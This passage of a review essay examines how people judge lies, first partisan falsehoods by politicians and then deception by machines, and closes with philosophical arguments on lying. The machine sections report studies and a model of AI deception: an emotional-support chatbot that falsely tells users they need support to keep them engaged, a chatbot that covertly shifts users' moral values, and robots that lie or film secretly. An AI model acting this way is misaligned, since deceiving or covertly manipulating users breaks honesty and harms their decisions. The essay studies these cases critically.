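| First four | Democrat | −0.22 | −0.75 |
| Next two | Republican | −0.22 | −1.45 |
| Next two | Democrat | −0.92 | −1.38 |

Supporters of both parties were more lenient towards their own politician. The adjusted ratings from his own side were still all below zero, so people with average views on the two excuses found the falsehood slightly unjustifiable. Without the adjustment, people tended to rate their own side's falsehoods as slightly more justifiable than not. Much of the approval a politician gets from supporters after making a false claim may therefore come from people who doubt that he did anything wrong.

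The excuses suggest that truth matters. In the first four experiments, participants who were one standard deviation more convinced that the statement was true rated it 0.83 points more justifiable, compared with 0.36 points for belief that Wooley was sincere. For comparison, the average gap between the two political sides was about 0.7 points. These figures are correlations, however, and people who think a claim about the minimum wage is true probably also like the policy it supports. This might explain why truth appears to matter more than sincerity here, although experiments on honest mistakes and failed lies suggest the opposite.

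Galak and Critcher combined the answers of 4,925 people who had judged a falsehood about policy. Only 692 of them (14%) thought both that the statement was probably false and that Wooley probably knew it. These 692 people provide the best test of whether agreement softens judgements of a known lie, and they were still more lenient towards their own side, by roughly half a point on the seven-point scale.

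### Which falsehoods supporters excuse

Galak and Critcher tested whether supporters simply favoured members of their own party, in which case they would excuse all kinds of falsehoods. In the experiments on gun control and affirmative action, Wooley made a false claim either about the policy or about his own past, inventing a personal connection to the issue. The gap between the two sides was about 0.8 points for policy falsehoods but only about 0.2 for personal ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

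Participants thought Wooley was much more likely to believe the policy falsehoods than the ones about his own life. That makes sense, because a politician can easily be wrong about the effects of gun control but should know what happened to him. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but a single question about what he believed may not measure it fully.

A later experiment, with 3,781 participants, tested a falsehood that would help the party without promoting its policies. Wooley either made a false claim about guns and crime or falsely tweeted on election day that queues at certain polling stations were four hours long and that anyone not already waiting would be unable to vote. Most voters in those areas supported the other party. Participants judged their own side more leniently by about 0.3 points for the tweet, less than half the gap of about 0.7 points for the claim about guns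 and crime.

In a follow-up with 907 people, supporters were less likely than opponents to think that Wooley wanted to reduce turnout, so some of the remaining leniency may come from a more charitable view of his motives. The researchers also varied whether voters could see the tweet before the polls closed or, because of a mistake, only afterwards. This made no detectable difference to partisan leniency.

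The last result bears on whether people excuse these falsehoods because of their consequences. A tweet that nobody sees until after the election cannot change the outcome, so an observer who judged by actual results should have cared about the timing. In another experiment, Galak and Critcher found no evidence that people excuse policy falsehoods because such falsehoods are more effective at getting laws passed. Mueller's explanation, that supporters see a lie as an acceptable and perhaps necessary means to a higher moral end, relies more on consequences. But an observer could still value the politician's intention to help the cause, whatever he achieved.

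### Loyalty as a sign of good character

Galak and Critcher explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of trustworthiness. A politician has general trustworthiness if people of both parties can trust him, and partisan trustworthiness if his own party can trust him more than the other party can. They measured both by asking how far Democrats and Republicans could each trust Wooley, on scales from 1 to 7. The sum of the two answers gives general trustworthiness, and the difference gives partisan trustworthiness.

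In an experiment with 713 participants, supporters and opponents agreed that Wooley's own party could trust him more, but disagreed about whether that was good. Among participants who saw him as especially partisan, supporters' and opponents' judgements of his falsehood differed by nearly 0.9 points. Among those who did not, the difference was about 0.2 points and not statistically significant.

Participants also estimated how likely Wooley was to do ten everyday things outside politics, such as returning a lost item or lying on his tax return. The more supporters thought their own side could trust him and the other side could not, the better they expected him to behave. Galak and Critcher conclude that people see loyalty to their own group as evidence of good character in general. But the researchers did not directly vary how much each side could trust him, so people who already liked Wooley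 might have rated him as both loyal and good.

### An honest politician and a dishonest one

The final experiment, with 1,090 participants, compared false and honest support for the same position, a comparison that most of this research lacks. Wooley supported his party's position on guns in every version. In the false version, he backed it up with a claim that research did not support. As a Democrat, he claimed that gun ownership increases crime, and as a Republican, that it reduces it. In the honest version, he told his followers that gun ownership has no effect on crime but still supported his party's position.

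Participants who read the false version thought Wooley was less trustworthy in general. They also thought both parties could trust him less, though the drop was smaller for his own party, according to ratings for each party calculated from the published averages.

| How far each party can trust him | Honest version | False version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own party | 5.19 | 4.62 | −0.57 |
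| The other party | 3.90 | 3.03 | −0.87 |

Partisan trustworthiness rose only because the falsehood damaged trust across the political divide more than trust within the party. Supporters may still have given Wooley credit for this. In an analysis of the earlier experiments, a politician's own side valued his being untrustworthy to the other party about as much as his being trustworthy to his own.

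Participants also estimated how likely he was to behave well or badly in everyday life. The researchers subtracted the average estimate for bad behaviour from the average for good behaviour, and adjusted for what each participant already thought of politicians from that party. The published results imply that the falsehood lowered this score by about 7 percentage points among his supporters and 14 among his opponents. The margin of error on the 7 points is roughly 4 or 5, so supporters probably did think worse of the liar than of the honest politician.

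This differs from the pattern that Mueller and Skitka describe, in which a shared cause seems to benefit honest and dishonest speakers alike. Here it mainly helped the dishonest politician, since the two sides differed in their view of that politician but not significantly in their view of the honest one.

The experiment may overstate or understate the value of honesty, because the honest Wooley did more than avoid a false claim. He volunteered a fact that weakened one of his own party's arguments. Some people may have admired his candour, while some supporters may have thought it disloyal. A politician who made an ordinary true claim for his party's policy would be a better comparison.

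### Voters who defend a "deeper truth"

Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Truth Trumps Facts* that voters do more than make excuses for their own side. They distinguish between factual flexibility (mistaking a false statement for fact because it suits one's politics) and moral flexibility (changing the standard by which one judges a statement). A morally flexible voter demands evidence from opponents but only requires an ally's statement to express an important message.

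Over 3,900 American voters took part in six online surveys between 2018 and 2023. Participants read a statement by a real politician and a note that independent fact-checkers had found it false. Most of the statements came from Donald Trump, but later surveys also included Joe Biden, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ron DeSantis. Participants said whether the statement was based on objective evidence or subjective impressions, and whether it was true. They also said whether it was more important for the statement to rest on evidence or "to send the right message about American priorities".

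MIT Sloan's *Flexible morals* (2024) gives average ratings for Trump's statements, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Trump supporters | Non-supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Based on objective evidence | 3.65 | 2.75 |
| True | 5.2 | 2.2 |

The gap between the two groups was more than three times as large for truth as for evidence. One statement was about a caravan of migrants heading for the southern US border. Ethan Poskanzer, one of the researchers, says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facts ignored* that when people called it true, they meant that they wanted a stricter immigration policy.

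Democrats shifted their standards similarly. Ocasio-Cortez posted the misleading claim that police brutality was a leading cause of death for young men in general. When asked how people should judge the claim, Democrats were 1.4 points closer than Republicans to the "right message" end of a seven-point scale. Biden wrongly suggested that people vaccinated against COVID-19 could not spread the disease. One of his voters acknowledged that there was "no vaccine that can completely, utterly stop it" but thought his statement was appropriate because it encouraged people to do the right thing.

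That voter clearly knew the claim was false and defended it anyway. The average ratings are harder to interpret, because a statement can be true even if the speaker has no evidence for it. A Trump supporter who rated the caravan statement low on evidence and high on truth may have meant that it expressed a deeper truth about immigration, or that Trump had probably guessed correctly. Participants' answers about which standard matters more are better evidence of moral flexibility, because they don't depend on what participants mean by "true".

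The pattern was weaker in a 2021 survey about Trump's claim that the 2020 election was "rigged" or "stolen". The respondents, who had all voted for Trump in 2016, tended to say that the claim was based on objective evidence. Poskanzer suggests that this was because Trump and his allies had presented it as a factual claim. It was also widely believed, and people who believe that an election was stolen have no need to defend the claim as a deeper truth. Arceneaux and Truex's *Donald Trump and the Lie*, which used 40 days of polls with more than 20,000 responses, describes the lie as "pervasive and sticky".

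Some Trump supporters recognised that the claim lacked evidence. Minjae Kim, who led the research, says in Civil Beat's *Why Voters Often Defend Political Misinformation* (2024) that even these supporters were more likely to see the claim as important for American priorities, because they believed the political system was illegitimate and stacked against them.

All the statements in these surveys were false or misleading, so participants never compared a dishonest ally with an honest one. A voter who says that the message matters more than the evidence might still prefer a politician who conveys the same message accurately. According to Davis's *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements*, the researchers also acknowledge that their samples were not nationally representative, that their measures were new, and that they studied only one kind of political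 misinformation.

### Imagining that a falsehood could have been true

Daniel Effron's experiments suggest how people can excuse a claim that they know is false. After Trump's inauguration in 2017, his spokespeople said that it had drawn the largest crowd in history. When journalists questioned this, the spokespeople implied that more people would have come in better weather. Effron tested whether this argument would make the original claim seem less unethical, even though it couldn't make the claim true.

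*When We Don't Find Lying Immoral*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, describes three experiments in which 2,783 Americans read political claims and learned that they were false. Some claims suited Trump's supporters, such as one about the size of the crowd at his inauguration. Others suited Hillary Clinton's supporters, such as a journalist's false report that Trump had removed a bust of Martin Luther King Jr. from the Oval Office. Half the participants first thought about how the claim could have been true, for example by considering whether Trump would have removed the bust if he could have got away with it. Everyone then rated how unethical it was to tell the falsehood.

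In *It could have been true*, Effron reports that counterfactual thinking, or thinking about what could have happened, made participants judge a falsehood less harshly when it fitted their politics. It also made them judge a politician who told the falsehood as more moral and less deserving of punishment. When the falsehood did not fit their politics, the effect was smaller and less reliable, partly because they found the imagined alternative implausible. Nearly everyone still recognised that the claims were false.

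Imagining that a false claim might come true can have a similar effect. Effron and Helgason (2022), in *The Moral Psychology of Misinformation*, give the example of the false claim that guns kill 500 Americans a day, about four times the real figure. Imagining that this might happen one day strengthens people's sense that guns kill a lot of people, though it doesn't make them believe that it happens now. *It Might Become True* (2022) reports that such thoughts also made participants more inclined to share a falsehood on social media.

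Effron and Helgason call the broader message of a claim its gist, and suggest two reasons why people are more lenient towards falsehoods that suit their politics. People may set lower moral standards for their own side, or they may apply the same standard but think that the gist is true. If the second explanation is right, people who excuse a falsehood still care about truth, but are judging the gist instead of the literal words. This would also help explain why Trump supporters in the surveys by Kim and colleagues gave his statements higher ratings for truth than for evidence.

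People can also be lenient for reasons that have little to do with truth or politics. Effron and Helgason review experiments in which participants judged fake headlines less unethical to share if they had seen them earlier in the study, even though they knew the headlines were false. The effect was similar whether or not a headline suited their politics, and probably occurs because people are less angry when they see a falsehood again. Encouraging participants to base their judgements on reason weakened the effect of repetition, but did not significantly weaken the effect of imagination.

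Like the surveys on deeper truth, these experiments included only falsehoods. They show that people can condemn a known falsehood more or less strongly, but they don't show whether supporters would rate an honest politician higher.

### Indifference to truth or a trade-off

This research could mean that truth counts for little once people agree with a cause, or that people value truth but weigh it against loyalty and the cause. Supporters would be more lenient than opponents in either case, so the gap between the parties doesn't show which reading is right. Comparing how supporters rate an honest and a dishonest politician on their own side could help, because they should rate the two about equally only if truth counts for little.

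The two studies that made this comparison support the trade-off. Mueller and Skitka report that participants on all sides valued honesty, and in Galak and Critcher's final experiment, people thought worse of a politician on their own side when he made a false claim. The second result is stronger evidence because its size is known, though it concerns predictions about his character rather than whether his words were acceptable.

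The published figures from the same experiment imply that participants rated an honest politician from the other party about 5 points higher for everyday morality than a dishonest one from their own. The margin of error is also about 5 points, so the two ratings may be close to equal. The comparison also leaves out participants' prior opinions of each party's politicians, which could easily outweigh the difference in an actual election.

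Supporters' reluctance to admit that their side said anything false also fits the trade-off better. If they didn't care about truth, they would have no reason to deny the falsehood or look for a truer message behind it. Some may believe the claim, and others may defend it to show loyalty. But supporters who openly accept that their politician lied for the cause seem fairly uncommon. Only about one in seven of the participants who judged Galak and Critcher's policy falsehoods, supporters and opponents combined, thought the politician had probably lied.

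## How people judge machines that deceive or persuade

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Humans Judge Machines* that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If this applies to lying, people should give a machine little credit for a well-meant lie that goes wrong. They should also blame a machine much less than a human for a lie that does no harm, so truth would matter less when the speaker is a machine.

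That would differ from how people judge human liars. In the Number Game, observers thought worse of people who lied even when nobody's pay depended on the lie. Their judgements showed no detectable difference between lies that chance turned into a gain for the other player and lies that it turned into a loss.

### Outcomes and intentions

Hidalgo and colleagues gave 5,904 people in the United States short stories about either humans or machines. In one story, a forest fire threatens two towns. A politician or an algorithm can either save one town for certain or take a 50% chance of saving both and a 50% chance of losing both. When an attempt to save everyone failed in disasters like this, participants judged humans more favourably than machines.

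Participants also rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was. The researchers put these ratings on scales from 0 to 1 and used harm (H) and intention (I) to predict wrongness (W):

W = constant + b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI

| Who acts | Harm (b₁) | Intention (b₂) | Harm × intention (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

The last term makes the effect of harm depend on how intentional the action seems. Going from no harm to extreme harm raises judged wrongness by b₁ + b₃I. For a complete accident, that is 0.35 for a machine and 0.18 for a human. For a fully intentional act, it is 0.345 + 0.303 ≈ 0.65 for a machine and 0.182 + 0.513 ≈ 0.70 for a human. Harm therefore raises judged wrongness about twice as much for a machine as for a human when the act is an accident, but about equally when it is deliberate.

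A lie is deliberate, so these figures give little reason to expect that people will judge a lying machine more by its outcomes than they would a lying human. The figures may even suggest that outcomes would matter less for the machine, because participants usually saw a machine's actions as less intentional. If participants rated a machine's lie at 0.6 for intention and a human's at 1, the effect of harm would be 0.53 for the machine and 0.70 for the human.

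"Intention" in this model means how deliberate an action was, not how kind the motive was. The failed rescues are closer to a well-meant lie, and they suggest that machines get less credit for trying to help. But Hidalgo and colleagues call their principle a simplification, and the evidence supports this. Perceived harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in how wrong people judged an action to be, for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained 2% at most.

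A person who judges by harm may still care about truth. Participants decided for themselves how harmful each action was, so anyone who thinks being deceived is bad in itself could have counted the lie as part of the harm.

The book's final chapter retells an Isaac Asimov story about Herbie, a mind-reading robot that must not hurt people. Herbie tells a scientist that the colleague she loves also loves her, although the colleague is engaged to someone else. The lie spares her feelings until she finds out. Hidalgo and colleagues ask how readers would judge Herbie if he were human, but they use the story to show how moral rules can conflict. They did not ask participants to judge it, and none of the 28 additional scenarios in their appendix involves a lie.

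### The same deception by a human and a machine

Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) compared human and AI deceivers more directly in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* They recruited 810 people in the United States, of whom 424 passed the attention checks and finished the survey. Participants read five stories about deception at work, involving a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. The deceiver was always a human for some participants and always an AI for others.

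In the only story printed in the paper, a marketing machine misleads people without ever giving false information. It knows that many people wrongly think a quarter is more than a third, and uses this to make its offer look better than a competitor's.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for an AI than for a human, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Question | Difference for an AI | Margin of error |
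|---|---|---|
| How permissible is the deceiver's behaviour? | +0.02 | ±0.35 |
| How permissible is it to use the deceiver's services? | +0.04 | ±0.41 |
| How far would you trust the deceiver? | −0.01 | ±0.41 |
| How responsible is the deceiver? | −0.30 | ±0.35 |
| How responsible is whoever benefits? | −0.53 | ±0.38 |

People judged the deception equally permissible whether a human or a machine carried it out. The trolley experiments also found no significant difference between human and machine persuaders, but this study could have detected a much smaller difference. The result fits the calculation above, in which harm counts about equally against humans and machines when they act deliberately.

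However, the study included no honest human or honest machine, so it cannot show how much truth matters in judgements of either. Observers might give both deceivers the same rating but rate an honest human higher than an honest machine. The penalty for deception would then be larger for the human.

The answers may also be unreliable. The published regression implies an average permissibility rating of about 7 out of 10, which is high for deceiving customers and the public. Participants who described themselves as more religious rated permissibility and trust higher, but also held everyone involved more responsible. Some of them may have favoured high numbers regardless of the question, and careless answers tend to hide real differences.

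Sarkadi and colleagues also varied whether the participant benefited from the deception, was its target, or had no part in it. The participant's role did not significantly change how permissible the deception seemed. Participants were not detectably more lenient towards a deceiver who worked for them, whereas supporters of a political party are more lenient towards falsehoods told for their side.

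Sarkadi and colleagues found only one significant difference between human and AI deceivers, which was that people held the beneficiary less responsible when an AI did the deceiving. This appears to conflict with Hidalgo and colleagues' finding that using AI shifts responsibility towards the top of an organisation, though that finding rests on a few scenarios about lewd advertising. One possible reason is that only the AI version of Sarkadi and colleagues' study asked about the machine's developers, which gave participants an extra party to hold responsible.

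### Three deceptive robots

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, compared different kinds of deception by robots. Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories:

- **Comforting lie:** Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot says he will be home soon.
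- **Pretended discomfort:** A robot working in a shop is helping to carry a large couch. It cannot feel anything, but says it will be really sore tomorrow. A worker tells it to stop and asks someone else to take over.
- **Hidden camera:** A robot cleans a holiday home and secretly films the guest.

| Story | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
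| Comforting lie | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Pretended discomfort | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |
| Hidden camera | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |

Participants found the comforting lie and the pretended discomfort about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. They disapproved most of the robot with the hidden camera, although it said nothing false. Participants therefore did not rank the robots only by whether their words were true.

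The reasons people gave suggest what influenced their judgements. When asked how they would justify the comforting lie, 98 of 169 participants mentioned sparing Maria's feelings or preventing harm, and only 10 said it could not be justified. For the hidden camera, 38 of 161 offered one of the common justifications, such as security, and 58 said it could not be justified.

Maria's case also meets several of the community standards that Levine found for lies between humans. Maria is fragile, the truth would confuse her, and she can do nothing about her husband's death. Participants may therefore have applied the same standards to the robot. Rosero and colleagues did not include a human carer who tells the same lie, so the experiment cannot show whether people judge a robot more strictly or more leniently than a human. Opinions about the comforting lie also varied widely, with a standard deviation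 of 59 points.

The stories differ in too many ways to show which feature of a deception matters most. The pretended discomfort leaves a colleague with extra work, and the camera invades a guest's privacy. Participants might have approved of a robot that faked pain to teach a child to be gentle, and might have condemned one that lied about the outside world to sell something.

Participants' answers differ from the publisher's summary of the study, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, which says that people usually blame third parties such as developers for unacceptable deceptions. In the hidden camera story, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the house as another deceiver, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the story about pretended discomfort, which people also disapproved of, about three quarters named nobody except the robot. Participants mentioned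 programmers most often, 36 times, in the story about the comforting lie, which they tended to approve of. Moreover, Rosero and colleagues asked who else had engaged in deception, which is not quite the same as asking who deserved blame.

### Lies that keep people talking

Maria's robot has nothing to gain from its lie, but a company that sells an emotional support chatbot may profit when users keep talking to it. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) use a mathematical model in *Sweet Little Lies* to work out when such a chatbot would lie. They did not survey anyone, so the model is not direct evidence of how observers judge these lies, but it helps show who gains from them.

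In the model, a user is either in a bad emotional state and needs support, or in a good one and does not. The chatbot knows which, but the user does not. The probability that the user needs support is p, and the user will keep talking only if they think this probability is at least x. If p is below x, the user leaves unless the chatbot changes their mind.

The chatbot gets the most engagement by telling everyone who needs support the truth, and telling some of the others that they need it too. The share of users in a good state who hear this lie is:

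p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

For example, if p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, the chatbot lies to about 43% of the users who don't need support. Out of 100 users, 30 need support and are told so, and 30 of the other 70 are falsely told the same thing. A user who gets this message therefore has a 50% chance of needing support, which is just enough to make them stay. If the chatbot lied more often, that chance would fall below 50% and the message would no longer give users enough reason to stay.

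Pahuja and colleagues conclude that these lies increase engagement without making users worse off on average. In the example, a user gains 0.5 by staying when they need support or by leaving when they don't, and otherwise gains nothing. Without a message, all 100 users leave, and the 70 who are fine make the right choice, so the average gain is 0.35. With the lying chatbot, the 30 who need support and the 40 who hear that they are fine make the right choice, so the average is again 0.35.

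But this compares the lying chatbot with a silent one. If the chatbot always told the truth, all 100 users would make the right choice and the average gain would be 0.5. The researchers assume that users would leave whether the chatbot was truthful or silent, but users who could rely on its message would stay whenever they needed support. In this model, the lies cancel the whole benefit of an informed chatbot.

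Lying is harder for the chatbot when users have some idea of how they are doing. If their own impression is right 75% of the time, the share of lies that works best for the chatbot falls by two thirds, to about 14% in the example.

These lies also offer no comfort, because they tell people who are fine that something is wrong. An observer who knew why the chatbot lied would probably judge these lies more like the selfish lies in the Number Game than like the lie told to Maria.

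People may not notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with an ordinary one. The persuasive chatbot shifted their judgements by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise it was trying to persuade them, and found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

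The participants gave those ratings without knowing that hidden persuasion had happened, so the ratings don't show how they would judge it morally. In the negotiation experiments on misleading with the truth, by contrast, people gave their ratings after learning what the other side had concealed. A survey of satisfied chatbot users could therefore miss objections they would have if they knew the facts.

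### Perceived dishonesty across 100 uses of AI

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of cases. Its 589 American participants each considered 12 of 100 ways to use or treat AI. For each one, they ticked whether they thought it was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether they thought it made people less accountable, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

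The five qualities together explained 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. For organisational uses, the model predicts that an application everyone called dishonest would score 2.27 points lower than one nobody called dishonest, if the other four qualities were the same. For personal uses, the predicted difference was 1.16 points.

The 91.4% figure is high partly because averaging the ratings removes disagreement between people. Differences between the applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings.

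The study also doesn't show that false statements cause disapproval. The researchers did not vary whether anything was true, and "dishonest" was a participant's opinion. People may call something dishonest because they already dislike it. For instance, 38% ticked "dishonest" for allowing an AI to make decisions about launching nuclear bombs, although the description mentions no false statement. People may similarly call a misleading statement a lie to condemn it.

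Third, dishonest acts often have other faults. Participants gave an average acceptability rating of 1.50 to a company feeding an AI false data to bias its results, which 95% called dishonest. They gave 3.89, close to neutral, to someone lying to their own AI assistant about their preferences, which 71% called dishonest. The two acts differed more in acceptability than in perceived dishonesty, probably because biased results can hurt other people, whereas the lie to the assistant mostly affects the person who tells it.

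To address the second problem, Eriksson and colleagues calculated each quality separately among people who found an application acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two. This prevents an application from seeming more dishonest just because more people dislike it. The five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation, so general dislike is unlikely to account for the whole pattern. But that figure covers all five qualities, not dishonesty alone, and the adjustment doesn't address the third problem.

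None of the 100 items describes a machine lying to a user. The researchers removed general deception from the draft list because it would be a moral concern with or without AI. Most of the items that participants found very dishonest involve people deceiving an AI or tampering with it.

### False claims about using AI

Researchers must vary whether a claim is true to find out whether falsity itself causes disapproval. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) did this with 401 Americans, although the speaker was a company rather than a machine. Participants imagined finding a health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the scenario, they later became ill, received less cover than they expected, and learned whether the insurer had used AI to calculate it.

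They then rated how betrayed they felt, their attitude to the company and how likely they were to renew the policy, all from 1 to 7.

| Insurer's claim | What it did | Betrayal | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | Used AI | 5.06 | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Uses AI | Did not use AI | 5.20 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Does not use AI | Used AI | 5.51 | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Does not use AI | Did not use AI | 4.37 | 3.39 | 3.06 |

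Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared insurers that made the same claim, either truthfully or falsely. Falsely denying the use of AI raised people's sense of betrayal by 1.14 points compared with a true denial. Falsely claiming to use AI raised it by only 0.14 points compared with a true claim, which was not a significant difference. The effect of truth therefore depended on which claim the company made. The researchers suggest that consumers have come to expect exaggerated claims about AI but suspect something sinister when a company hides its use of AI.

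A simpler explanation is that participants reacted separately to the lie and to the use of AI, since each of these comparisons changes both. On average, they felt 0.64 points more betrayed when the claim was false and 0.50 points more when the insurer had used AI to calculate the cover. The false denial adds both a lie and AI, so betrayal rises by 0.64 + 0.50 = 1.14 points. The false boast adds a lie but removes the AI, so betrayal rises by only 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14 points. People may therefore dislike the boast as a lie but be relieved that no AI decided their cover.

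Comparing insurers that did the same thing supports this explanation. Among insurers that used AI, betrayal ratings were 0.45 points higher for the one that denied it than for the one that admitted it. Among those that did not use AI, ratings were 0.83 points higher for the one that falsely boasted of using it than for the honest one. The margin of error on each difference is about 0.4 points, so both lies appear to have made people feel more betrayed. However, the insurers in each comparison differed in what they claimed as well as in whether the claim was true. Every version of this design has a similar limitation, because the only way to change whether a given claim is true is to change what the company did.

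Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla describe attitudes and purchase intentions as moral judgements, but they did not ask whether the insurer had acted wrongly. When insurers did not use AI, lying about this lowered attitudes by 0.95 points and the likelihood of renewing by 0.84. When they did use AI, lying lowered attitudes by 0.37 points and the likelihood of renewing by 0.09, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Customers were already unhappy that an AI had set their cover, so their ratings had little room to fall.

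The betrayal score is closer to a moral judgement, but one of its five items is "I felt lied to", and a false claim would raise the score on that item almost automatically. Every version also ends with disappointing cover, so the experiment cannot show how customers would react to a lie about AI if the insurer had treated them generously.

### General attitudes and particular verdicts

In the second trolley experiment, most participants objected to machine persuasion in general, but this objection had no detectable effect on how they judged particular messages.

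The insurance experiment shows a similar gap in the opposite direction. Participants' general attitude to AI was slightly favourable, with an unadjusted average of 4.25 out of 7, but they still felt more betrayed when an AI had calculated their cover. The correlation between general attitude and betrayal was only −0.165, so attitude accounted for less than 3% of the variation in betrayal.

Reading about particular cases may also influence people's general attitudes to AI. Hidalgo and colleagues asked participants for their opinions about AI at the end of their survey. Those who had read the stories about machines were more worried than those who had read the same stories about humans, probably because most of the stories described something going wrong. A poll that follows alarming examples could therefore make people seem more opposed to AI than they usually are.

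People who object to lying machines in general can still approve of the robot's lie to Maria, because they know from her story that she is ill, the truth would hurt her, and the robot gains nothing by lying.

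## Philosophical arguments on whether a true argument can still wrong someone

A survey can show how many people approve of the robot's lie to Maria, but deciding whether they are right to approve takes argument. The claim that truthfulness is necessary for permissible persuasion means that every permissible attempt is truthful, so one permissible lie would refute it. The claim that truthfulness is sufficient means that every truthful attempt is permissible, so one truthful attempt that wrongs someone would refute it. Either counterexample would count even if most people misjudged it.

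Both claims are about whether the speaker is truthful rather than whether the statement is true, because few people think an honest and careful mistake wrongs the listener in the way a lie does.

### How a lie uses the hearer's own reasoning

The best-known argument that truthfulness is necessary goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as means. Later philosophers have developed it in terms of autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life, often when writing about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". It also describes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulators don't switch off a person's ability to respond to reasons, but exploit it for their own ends. Applied to lies, the argument goes like this:

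1. People govern their lives by working out what they have reason to do.
2. A lying persuader supplies a false reason, and relies on the hearer's own reasoning to get from there to the conclusion the liar wants.
3. The hearer has not agreed to this, and the lie would fail if the liar asked for agreement.
4. Steering someone's reasoning towards a chosen end without their agreement uses that person merely as a means.
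5. It is wrong to use a person merely as a means.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to lie in order to persuade.

When a doctor lies to a patient about a tablet's side effects, the lie may work because the patient reasons well from what she told him. He wants to avoid a stroke, believes the tablet is harmless, and so decides to take it.

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) uses a "sunlight test" that supports the third premise. A method of persuasion fails the test if it can only work without the hearer's understanding and consent, so every ordinary lie fails.

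Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal still imposes an end on you, namely that you reach it. You might have preferred to give up the goal or pursue it differently. The argument also applies to a doctor who lies for a patient's own good, even if she says she is serving the patient's ends and not hers.

Sarah Buss objects that deception has little to do with autonomy. Deceived people still make their own choices, she argues, and an autonomous person would not reject all deception, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. The first point is weak. If the patient mainly wants to avoid dizziness, the lie leads him to choose the very thing he was trying to avoid, and it is odd to say that he governs his life as well as before. The second point is better, because it suggests that people would agree to some deceptions, and the autonomy argument depends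 on their not having agreed.

### The murderer at the door and the willing audience

In a 1797 essay, Kant held that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in your house. He added that if you say the victim is out, and he has in fact slipped away and meets the murderer in the street, you share responsibility for his death.

Few philosophers accept this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as no more appealing than the claim that an interrogator must never manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb.

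The first four premises still hold when someone lies to the murderer at the door, since the lie uses the murderer's reasoning for an end he doesn't share. The fifth must therefore be too strong. One way to weaken it is to say that using someone in this way is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Another is to say that it is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but some circumstances cancel that presumption completely.

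The two views differ when you could save your friend just as surely by bolting the door and saying nothing. If lying is pro tanto wrong, you should bolt the door, but if the murderer's plan cancels the presumption against lying, then lying is morally no worse. Both views allow you to lie when there is no other way to save him, so truthfulness is not strictly necessary. But the argument still shows that a lie normally needs a justification.

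Consensual deception is easier for defenders of the autonomy argument to accept, because the people involved have agreed to the rules, which makes the third premise false. A magician's audience pays to be fooled about where the coin is, and poker players accept that others will bluff. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead doesn't deceive anyone, since, as Cohen and Zultan note, deception is impossible where nobody presumes that the speaker vouches for the truth.

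Hard cases arise when people disagree about the rules. Breakey gives the example of someone who needs a car and whose best friend sells cars. The buyer may expect a friend's frankness, while the seller thinks the usual rules of selling apply. Similarly, the participant in Levine's research who would rather hear that their dog had died peacefully expressed a general preference, which is weaker than giving a particular person permission to lie.

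### Truth as a means to trust and good decisions

Consequentialists think truth matters because true beliefs usually help people make good decisions and honesty lets them rely on one another. On this view, a lie is wrong when it does more harm than good, so lying to a murderer at the door to protect his intended victim is permissible.

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses a version of this view by the philosopher Stephen John. John thinks scientists should communicate only claims that are well established in their field, but need not always be fully honest when they do. If a policymaker would ignore a carefully qualified estimate about climate change, a scientist may be justified in giving a falsely precise one, as long as it leads the policymaker to a well-established conclusion.

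McKenna makes two objections. First, the argument depends on the stakes, so even if it works for climate change, it won't extend to scientific questions where public error would do little harm. Second, by John's own analysis, people reject science partly because they suspect that scientists are serving their own interests, and scientists who aren't fully truthful give them a reason to think so.

The second objection is itself consequentialist, and it leads to the view that people should follow a general rule of honesty instead of judging each lie separately. Suppose, for example, that a lie does 10 units of good, but does 200 units of harm to trust if anyone discovers it. The expected benefit is 10 − 200p, where p is the chance of discovery, so the lie is worth telling only if p is below 5%. A persuader who puts the chance at 2% when it is really 10% expects the lie to do 6 units of good,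 but on average it does 10 units of harm.

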